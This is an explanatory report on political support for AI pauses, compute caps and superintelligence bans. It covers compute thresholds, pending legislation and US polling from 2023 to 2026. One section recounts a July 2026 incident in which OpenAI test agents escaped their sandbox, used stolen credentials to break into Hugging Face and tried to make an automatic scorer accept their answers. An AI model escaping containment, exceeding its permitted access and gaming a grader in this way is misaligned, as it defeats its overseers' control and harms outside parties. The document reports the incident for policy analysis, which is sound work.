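# Political support for global compute limits and AI pauses

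## What people are asked to support: slowing, pausing, capping or banning

Since 2023, scientists, company leaders, politicians and many members of the public have asked governments to slow, pause, cap or ban the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Polls show wide sympathy for such limits. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China, where most of that development takes place, had adopted a pause or a cap. Slowing, pausing, capping and banning are different measures, and a person can consistently favour one and oppose another, although press reports and campaigners often conflate them.

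The systems at issue are called frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term has no agreed legal definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists some definitions based on capability relative to today's best models, some that add the potential for severe harm to public safety, and others based on the amount of computation. It also lists the view that the term is hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, define the frontier by relative capability, so it moves whenever a better model appears.

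Most proposals for limits use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute measures danger only indirectly, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a model to test and can miss hazards that nobody foresaw. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which keeps the number of actors small. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States and ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek in China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

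### Five kinds of measure

Oversight measures are the mildest of the five. They include tests, audits, incident reports and licences, and development continues under supervision. They last as long as the law behind them, and a state can adopt them on its own. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The United States had a reporting rule at 10²⁶ FLOP under an executive order that has since been revoked (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

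A slowdown, or "pacing", means slower progress at the frontier without a halt. It is easy to endorse but hard to check because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A company can slow its own work alone, but it needs its competitors to do the same to slow the whole frontier. In a narrow example of a slowdown, OpenAI (2026) announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it patched the flaws behind a July 2026 security incident.

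A pause is a temporary halt to training systems above some level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets that level in FLOP. Some pauses have a fixed length, like the six months that an open letter requested in March 2023. Others last until certain conditions are met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would keep its pause until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place.

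One country can pause alone, but the benefit may be short-lived. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. How a halt ends also matters to anyone deciding whether to join. Finke argues that a fixed term is easy to verify, but that developers who expect no renewal can use the time to prepare to scale up. Waiting for a council of experts to declare the risk lower would track the danger better, but would take away some national sovereignty. Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions that a new international organisation would write. A state withdrawing in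 extraordinary circumstances would have to give four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute used to train any one model. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with 10²¹ or more. The cap has no end date, but an international agency could lift it given compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues also set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring from 10²². Miotti's draft also covers possession and use, so on its face it would have taken the leading chatbots of 2023 out of service, whereas Scher and colleagues would leave current models running.

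As Finke points out, a compute cap does not pause AI development, even if it is set below the amount of compute that developers commonly use. Developers can still improve their models with better data and algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. Both treaties depend on states agreeing, above all the United States and China.

A superintelligence ban forbids AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, regardless of the compute behind it. The ban may be permanent or may end when stated conditions are met. Signers of an October 2025 statement specified scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". What a ban covers depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mean AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill,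 also includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On that wording, the ban also covers human-level AI, and perhaps soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that the company's new model Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence. A country can enact such a ban domestically, but Scher and colleagues hold that a halt works only if it extends to all countries.

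The order of severity is approximate, because a cap far above any planned training run would restrict nobody for years, while a six-month pause starting tomorrow would take effect immediately.

Data-centre moratoria fall outside all five categories. When a town, county or state halts data-centre construction, the reason is usually power, water or land. The halt applies only in that place and does not limit what a company may train in its existing buildings or elsewhere. Someone may support such a halt without having a view on frontier AI.

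### What a compute line would catch

For large language models of the standard type, the European Commission gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The factor is six because running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

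The Commission's other method estimates compute from hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. In its worked example, 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip come to about 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would occupy 10,000 A100s for roughly eleven weeks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has estimated the training compute of many models. The table compares some of its figures, and two from Scher and colleagues for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, with three compute thresholds.

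| Model and developer | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes |

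A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-4 in 2023, which used twice that much compute, but not DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues class as near the frontier. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and mentions 22 more that might belong there. Many of the compute figures are rough. Where a developer published too little information, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

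Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, and there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that pace held from GPT-4 onwards, the largest runs of September 2026 would have used more than 200 times 10²⁵ FLOP, and a pause triggered at 10²⁵ FLOP would reach many companies well behind the leaders. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. But better algorithms mean that a given capability needs less compute each year, so Miotti expected to lower the threshold. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leaders has reason to raise it, while one who wants to keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere has reason to lower it. However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue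 in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden facilities becomes intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

The rules for counting compute also leave gaps. *Beyond Training* describes ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a compute threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or using more compute when the model runs. When a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the Commission's guidelines exclude the compute that went into the parent. Someone who supports "a cap at 10²⁵" therefore hasn't specified which compute should count toward it.

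### Three tests for a claim of support

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers paperwork and supervision under European law, but a halt under the bill before Congress. Claims of support that sound alike can therefore refer to very different policies, and three questions help tell them apart.

1. Which of the five measures does the person or body support? Approval of safety testing is no evidence of approval for a pause.
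2. Is the limit binding or voluntary? A binding limit is a pause, cap or ban that the law enforces with penalties. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell short, and says that none of them took meaningful steps to back up the words. The senator has a bill to promote, but the companies did make those promises without any legal penalty for breaking them.
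3. Does the supporter have the power to enact the measure? A government can legislate and a company can stop its own training. A survey respondent, a scientist or a single legislator can only press others to act.

OpenAI's July 2026 controls were a voluntary slowdown that the company had full power to carry out. Most signers of the October 2025 statement backed a prohibition, a much stronger measure, but had no power to impose it. The European Union has both the power to act and a binding law, which provides for oversight.

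### Turning points, March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: An open letter asks AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting rule.
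- May 2024: Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- August 2025: The European Union's duties for general-purpose models take effect.
- October 2025: Researchers, public figures and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
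- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- 3 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.
- 23–24 September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Senate and House versions, as The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, records.
- September 2026: Governments debate AI at the United Nations.
- November 2026: The United States holds midterm elections; Representative Yassamin Ansari urges Democrats to put a pause and a ban first.

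### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and had switched off the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets.

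Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it announced the finding the next day.

OpenAI then asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of 7 to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 that went on to take part in the attack. They found that the agents could already generate an answer to any of the test's problems, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers as legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's July statement, which had described an attempt to steal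 the solutions.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios's summary of the company's own technical report (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

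## What polls in the United States have found since 2023

Pollsters in the United States were asking about the speed of AI development three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2026 polls, between 59% and 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. Pollsters have asked less often about a pause or a ban, and most of the polls on these questions described below came from groups with a stake in the answer.

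### The first polls, 2023

In August 2023, five months after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, released a poll of 1,001 Americans that YouGov had conducted. Vox reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. When AIPI asked the question in more detail, 72% still wanted to slow down, but 15% wanted to speed up. The poll also asked about oversight, as distinct from a slowdown, and 65% wanted developers to demonstrate that advanced models are safe before releasing them, while 11% opposed this.

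In a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute found that 49% of American adults thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Support for specific measures was higher. A six-month pause was supported by 69%, government regulation that slows development by 71%, and a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans by 63%. At least 20% of the sample must therefore have supported a six-month pause without saying that AI development was too fast. When the Institute instead asked whether people opposed regulation that slows development, 37% said they did. This figure and the 71% in favour add up to more than 100%, so some of the support seems to depend on how the question was worded.

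### The Future of Life Institute's survey, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the pause letter of 2023 and campaigns for limits on AI. Two years later it commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The firm recruited people by text message and from an online panel, and interviewed them between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for the full sample. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives three main results, two of which happen to be 64%:

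- 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 64% supported an "immediate pause" on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.

The first result comes closest to measuring support for a superintelligence ban. According to Bryson Gillette's full survey report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of adults chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe.

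The other two results come from a list of approaches that respondents rated separately, so they could support more than one. At least 37% of the sample must have supported both an immediate pause and slow, heavily regulated development, although the two cannot be in force at the same time. The three most popular approaches were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software, all of which had more support than the pause. The survey did not ask the 64% who supported a pause whether they preferred it to regulation.

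Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or weeks of expert-level AI, and they were told of both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Opposition to expert-level AI was a little lower, with 17% wanting nobody ever to develop it and 40% wanting a halt until it was controllable and safe. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

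Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. Among those with high scores, 72% took the cautious position on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But an unusually high share of people who called themselves advanced or expert, 46%, supported unrestricted development.

In the same month, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults but did not ask about the pace of AI development or a pause. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. This question covered all AI, and the examples that respondents read included self-driving cars and music recommendations, so the result isn't directly comparable with FLI's 30% who would never allow superhuman AI. Still, outright rejection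 was a minority view in both surveys, and FLI's majority depends on people who would accept the technology under certain conditions.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Voters can want care without wanting a slowdown, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for limits than the size of the majority suggests.

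### The polls of 2026

When Fox News asked about the pace of AI in January, 59% of respondents said too quickly, 33% said at the right pace and 6% said too slowly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The question was about the "use" of AI (Bevan, *To AI or Not To AI?*, 2026), so someone tired of chatbots at work could answer "too quickly" without having a view on how companies train frontier models.

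Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that, among adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but this does not show whether they wanted it to develop more slowly.

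The highest figure comes from an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,549 adult citizens on 9–11 May, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. When asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", 71% chose "too fast", 27% "the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Respondents had no "not sure" option.

Three weeks later, in a poll from 29 May to 1 June, 65% said too quickly, 22% about the right pace and 1% too slowly. YouGov (2026) describes the questions in the two polls only as "similar". The 12% who gave none of these answers in the later poll probably explain the fall. Among those who did give one, 74% said too quickly, slightly more than the 71% in early May.

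Most Americans who think AI is moving too fast do not expect it to kill everyone. In the later poll, only 22% agreed that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). In FLI's earlier survey, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The two results are compatible because a risk can be a good reason for caution without being likely.

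YouGov asked about the pace of AI development again on 25–27 July, within a week of OpenAI's announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This time 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 24% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. Any alarm the attack may have caused did not show up in the answers to this question.

The autumn poll with the best sample was by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults by internet and telephone on 24–28 September. The Center drew them from a randomly recruited panel, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.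 About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In these answers, respondents were rating goals rather than measures such as a pause.

Also in late September, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published on 30 October, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. The question about building it covered companies rather than governments, and opposing a company's project is not quite the same as supporting a law against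 it. Both September polls predate the midterm elections.

### The results by measure

| Measure | Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | AIMS, 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow |
| Too fast | Fox News, January 2026 | Fox News | Voters | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly (on the "use" of AI) |
| Too fast | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Adults | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
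| Too fast | The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% too fast, 27% right pace, 2% too slowly |
| Too fast | YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Too fast | YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | YouGov | Americans | 63% too quickly, 24% about right, 2% too slowly |
| Too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | The Associated Press and NORC | 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
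| Slow down | AIPI/YouGov, August 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 Americans | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Slow down | AIMS, 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | 71% for government regulation that slows development |
| Slow down | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | 73% for slow, heavily regulated development |
| Slow down | Fox News, December 2025 | Fox News | Registered voters | 8 in 10 for a careful approach, 2 in 10 for rapid advancement |
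| Pause | AIMS, 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | 69% for a six-month pause |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | 64% for an immediate pause until proven safe |
| Ban | AIMS, 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | 63% for a ban on general AI smarter than humans |
| Ban | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | 64% against superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever |
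| Ban | Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Published under the firm's own name | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |
| Compute cap | None | | | |

Only the YouGov polls of June and July can show a trend, because they appear to have offered the same answer choices. The share of respondents who said "too quickly" fell from 65% to 63%, a change well within sampling error.

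These polls don't establish that more Americans think AI is developing too fast than did in 2023. The share saying "too fast" was 49% in the AIMS survey of 2023 and 64% in AP-NORC's poll of September 2026, but the two organisations asked different questions, and many more people were unsure in 2023. Among those who gave an opinion on the pace, the share was 60% in 2023 and 65% in September 2026. That five-point difference is smaller than the differences between pollsters within a single year, since the same calculation gives 60% (Fox News) to 75% (Pew) for the other 2026 polls.

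None of these polls included a question about a compute cap. The closest was another AIMS question from 2023, in which 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. That question was about facilities and gave no figure in FLOP. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 60% opposed a new data centre in their own community, but that question was not about training.

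Voters are divided on the international cooperation that a cap would need. A Fox News (2026) poll conducted on 15–18 May 2026 found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

### Party, age and sex

In all these polls that report views on AI's pace by party, most Democrats and most Republicans say AI is moving too fast. The gap between the parties varies a lot.

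| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | – | 54% |

The Republican share fell from 66% to 56% between YouGov's June and July polls, and AP-NORC's figure in September was close to the lower number. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have moved his party's voters, but the evidence is thin. The June poll included only about 500 Republicans, and in groups of that size a ten-point change is near the limit of what chance can produce. AP-NORC asked a different question of a different panel. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, similar shares of Republicans (47%) and Democrats (49%) rated AI as highly risky for society.

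Polls disagree about whether older or younger Americans are more critical of AI. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. AP-NORC, however, found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older, and the Fox News poll of December 2025 found that voters under 30 were more inclined to favor a slower pace than those aged 65 and above. Differences in what each group worries about may explain part of the disagreement. In YouGov's May poll, younger adults were more worried about losing jobs they depend on, even though fewer of them thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes views of AI and its speed as tilting negative even among younger adults.

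The difference between men and women is more consistent. Women were more likely than men to favour a slower pace in the Fox News poll of December 2025. In FLI's survey, women made up 55% of those who wanted superhuman AI delayed until safe or never built, while men made up 66% of those who wanted development to go ahead. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for women but not for men. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men rated AI as highly risky for society.

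### Polls paid for by campaigners

Two of the sponsors wanted policy to change. AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, used its 2023 results to press political leaders on the risks of AI, and FLI called its results "a clear mandate for policymakers". Although the Sentience Institute is a research group, it also urged policymakers to act in its write-up of the AIMS results.

Polls from these sponsors do not clearly show more support than independent polls. AIPI found 72% support for slowing down, and FLI found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development. Both figures are below the 8 in 10 who chose a careful approach in the Fox News poll, although that is an easier position to support. The 2026 figures on whether AI is moving too fast all come from news organisations, YouGov, Pew and AP-NORC, not from campaigners.

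Support for a pause or a ban is harder to check. The figures of 63% to 69% come from FLI and the Sentience Institute, and the finding that 58% oppose superintelligent AI comes from the firm that ran FLI's survey. The news organisations and universities that ran the other polls asked about pace, caution, risk or the government's priorities, so their results cannot confirm or contradict these figures.

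## How the wording of a question changes the support it finds

Three polls from June to September 2026 asked Americans about halting AI development, and their results look contradictory. In one, 68% supported a halt. In another, 21% chose a halt when safety rules were offered as an alternative. The third found that "very few" people wanted AI stopped. Two of the polls covered likely voters and the other covered all adults, but they differed more in the alternatives the pollsters offered.

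### Three polls on a halt

Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill and published the results on 9 September, six days after Sanders announced it. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% said they would support a temporary pause on advanced AI development together with a permanent ban on superintelligent programs, and 25% said they would oppose it. Among Democrats, 72% supported the proposal, compared with 70% of independent and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans.

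CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and offered them several answers between going ahead and stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that "very few think AI should be stopped completely" and that people would rather slow it down. Most thought the United States needs AI to compete and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. More wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. Stopping AI completely would go further than the Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt only advanced systems, so a person could consistently choose "slow down" in the poll and support the bill.

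The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full questions. One option, labelled "Ban", would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until research had proved that such systems would be safe. Despite its label, this option describes a pause, because the halt would end once that condition was met.

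AIPI set this ban against two alternatives. Sixty-three percent chose the ban over "No regulation", under which companies would face no new rules and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users". Support for the ban was 21% when the alternative was "Regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI that helps people make bioweapons or escapes human control.

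The two questions described the ban almost identically. The ban moved from the second option listed to the first, but that change could hardly explain a 42-point drop. The same people appear to have answered both questions. If so, at least 42% of the sample chose the ban in one question but not in the other.

Politico also asked about a pause that September, without describing a bill. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing.

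| Poll, 2026 | Halt on offer | Alternative | For the halt | For the alternative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Oppose the proposal | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| AIPI, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Politico, September | Pause on more advanced models | Continue development | 48% | 31% | 21% |
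| AIPI, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The highest and lowest figures in the table are 47 points apart. Changing the alternative moved support by 42 points within AIPI's poll alone, so the options offered could explain most of that gap. Timing probably explains much less. AIPI polled before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Data for Progress published its poll after the attack. But YouGov found no rise in concern when it asked about the pace of AI in July.

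AIPI's poll also made respondents choose between a halt and guardrails, while the bill in the Data for Progress poll combined them. Common Dreams describes the bill's pause as lasting until guardrails are set up, so a voter who mainly wanted guardrails had a reason to support it.

### Middle options, agreement and descriptions

AIPI's question pitting a ban against no regulation lacked a middle option. Many people wanted something in between, and most of them chose the ban when they could not choose that. None of AIPI's questions offered all three approaches together.

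Questions about pace show a milder form of the same effect. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people in March about the pace of AI, 57% said it was too fast, 26% said it was right, 2% said it was too slow and 15% were not sure. When a question offers only two choices, people in the middle must pick a side. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advancement despite potential errors.

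Fox News asked voters about the pace of AI development with and without a middle option, about a month apart. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters chose caution in the two-way question of December 2025. In January, when voters could also choose "the right pace", a third did, and only 59% said too quickly. These figures are consistent with a middle group that splits about three to two in favour of caution when it has to take a side. However, the questions also differed in other ways, and it is easier to endorse being careful than to say that something is moving too fast.

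Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, especially among people without a firm view. AIPI asked people whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 82% agreed. Only 21% of the same sample chose a ban over guardrails, although that ban would also have lasted only until research proved the technology safe. Part of the gap comes from differences in content, because the statement covered only AI smarter than humans and did not mention a law. But the statement also offered no alternative, mentioned no drawback, and took little thought to agree with. A pollster could measure the bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build such AI before they can demonstrate control over it. The Sentience Institute did something similar in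 2023 when it reversed its question on regulation that slows AI down, and agreement with the two versions added up to more than 100%.

Agreement was even higher, at 86%, for a "guaranteed 'off switch'" for the most powerful systems. The AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), notes that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem and that the question did not specify a mechanism. Respondents approved a goal, and the result does not show what they would accept if engineers could not provide such a switch.

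Some poll questions combine two proposals. Data for Progress described a package that would ban superintelligence and pause current development, so respondents who wanted only the ban had to give one answer for both. The 68% figure therefore does not measure support for either part separately.

In its comparison, AIPI, the poll's sponsor, also told respondents that the guardrails would stop AI from evading human control. Many supporters of a pause doubt that anyone can guarantee this. Respondents who heard that guardrails might fail could well have answered differently, so the 21% may understate support for a halt among people who know about that dispute.

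Sponsors also decide which risks to raise. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July 2026 about AI, social media and data centres. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that these voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families and wanted guardrails. Data for Progress partnered on a three-state poll with Guardrails Action, which Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes as an advocacy group for strong AI regulation.

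### Endorsers and costs

Pollsters began to vary the wording of a pause question within weeks of the March 2023 open letter. YouGov asked about the letter in three ways. One version included the fact that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and one included a short argument against a pause. Support ranged only from 58% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 23%. When the question included the opposing argument, 60% were in favour and 21% against.

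Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, suspected that respondents had raised these figures by giving the answer they thought the pollster wanted, which is known as a demand effect. In April 2023 it wrote a more neutral question, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". It recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed 2,444 responses. It then used a statistical model to adjust the results to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, education and party. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

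Support for a pause was seven to ten points lower in Rethink Priorities' poll than in YouGov's, but the neutral wording may not be the reason. Rethink Priorities compared its result with those of a pollster that used a different panel, rather than assigning different wordings to random groups. Two pollsters can differ by more than ten points even when their wording is very similar. Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, whereas Monmouth University had found 55% three months earlier. The difference on the pause is therefore weak evidence that the endorsers or the opposing argument changed many minds.

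No one seems to have run a comparable test of how names affect support for the 2026 bill. Sanders's name could put off some Republicans and attract some Democrats. Common Dreams's account of the Data for Progress poll does not mention whether respondents heard his name.

Polls have covered costs more, though mostly in questions about oversight. AIPI gave respondents arguments from supporters and critics before asking about several such measures. Critics of mandatory testing before release, for example, said it would slow innovation and give the government too much control, yet 71% supported it and 13% opposed it. Formal safety reviews had 65% support and government testing for national-security risks had 59%. Shared international safety standards had the least support, with 55% in favour and 26% against, after respondents read that such agreements could constrain American developers while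 China continued without restrictions.

AIPI's two questions about a ban did not include the arguments that a halt might delay new medicines or reduce economic growth, or that continuing AI development might be dangerous. Most people in the CBS poll thought AI can bring medical breakthroughs, so including the risk of delaying them might well reduce support for a pause.

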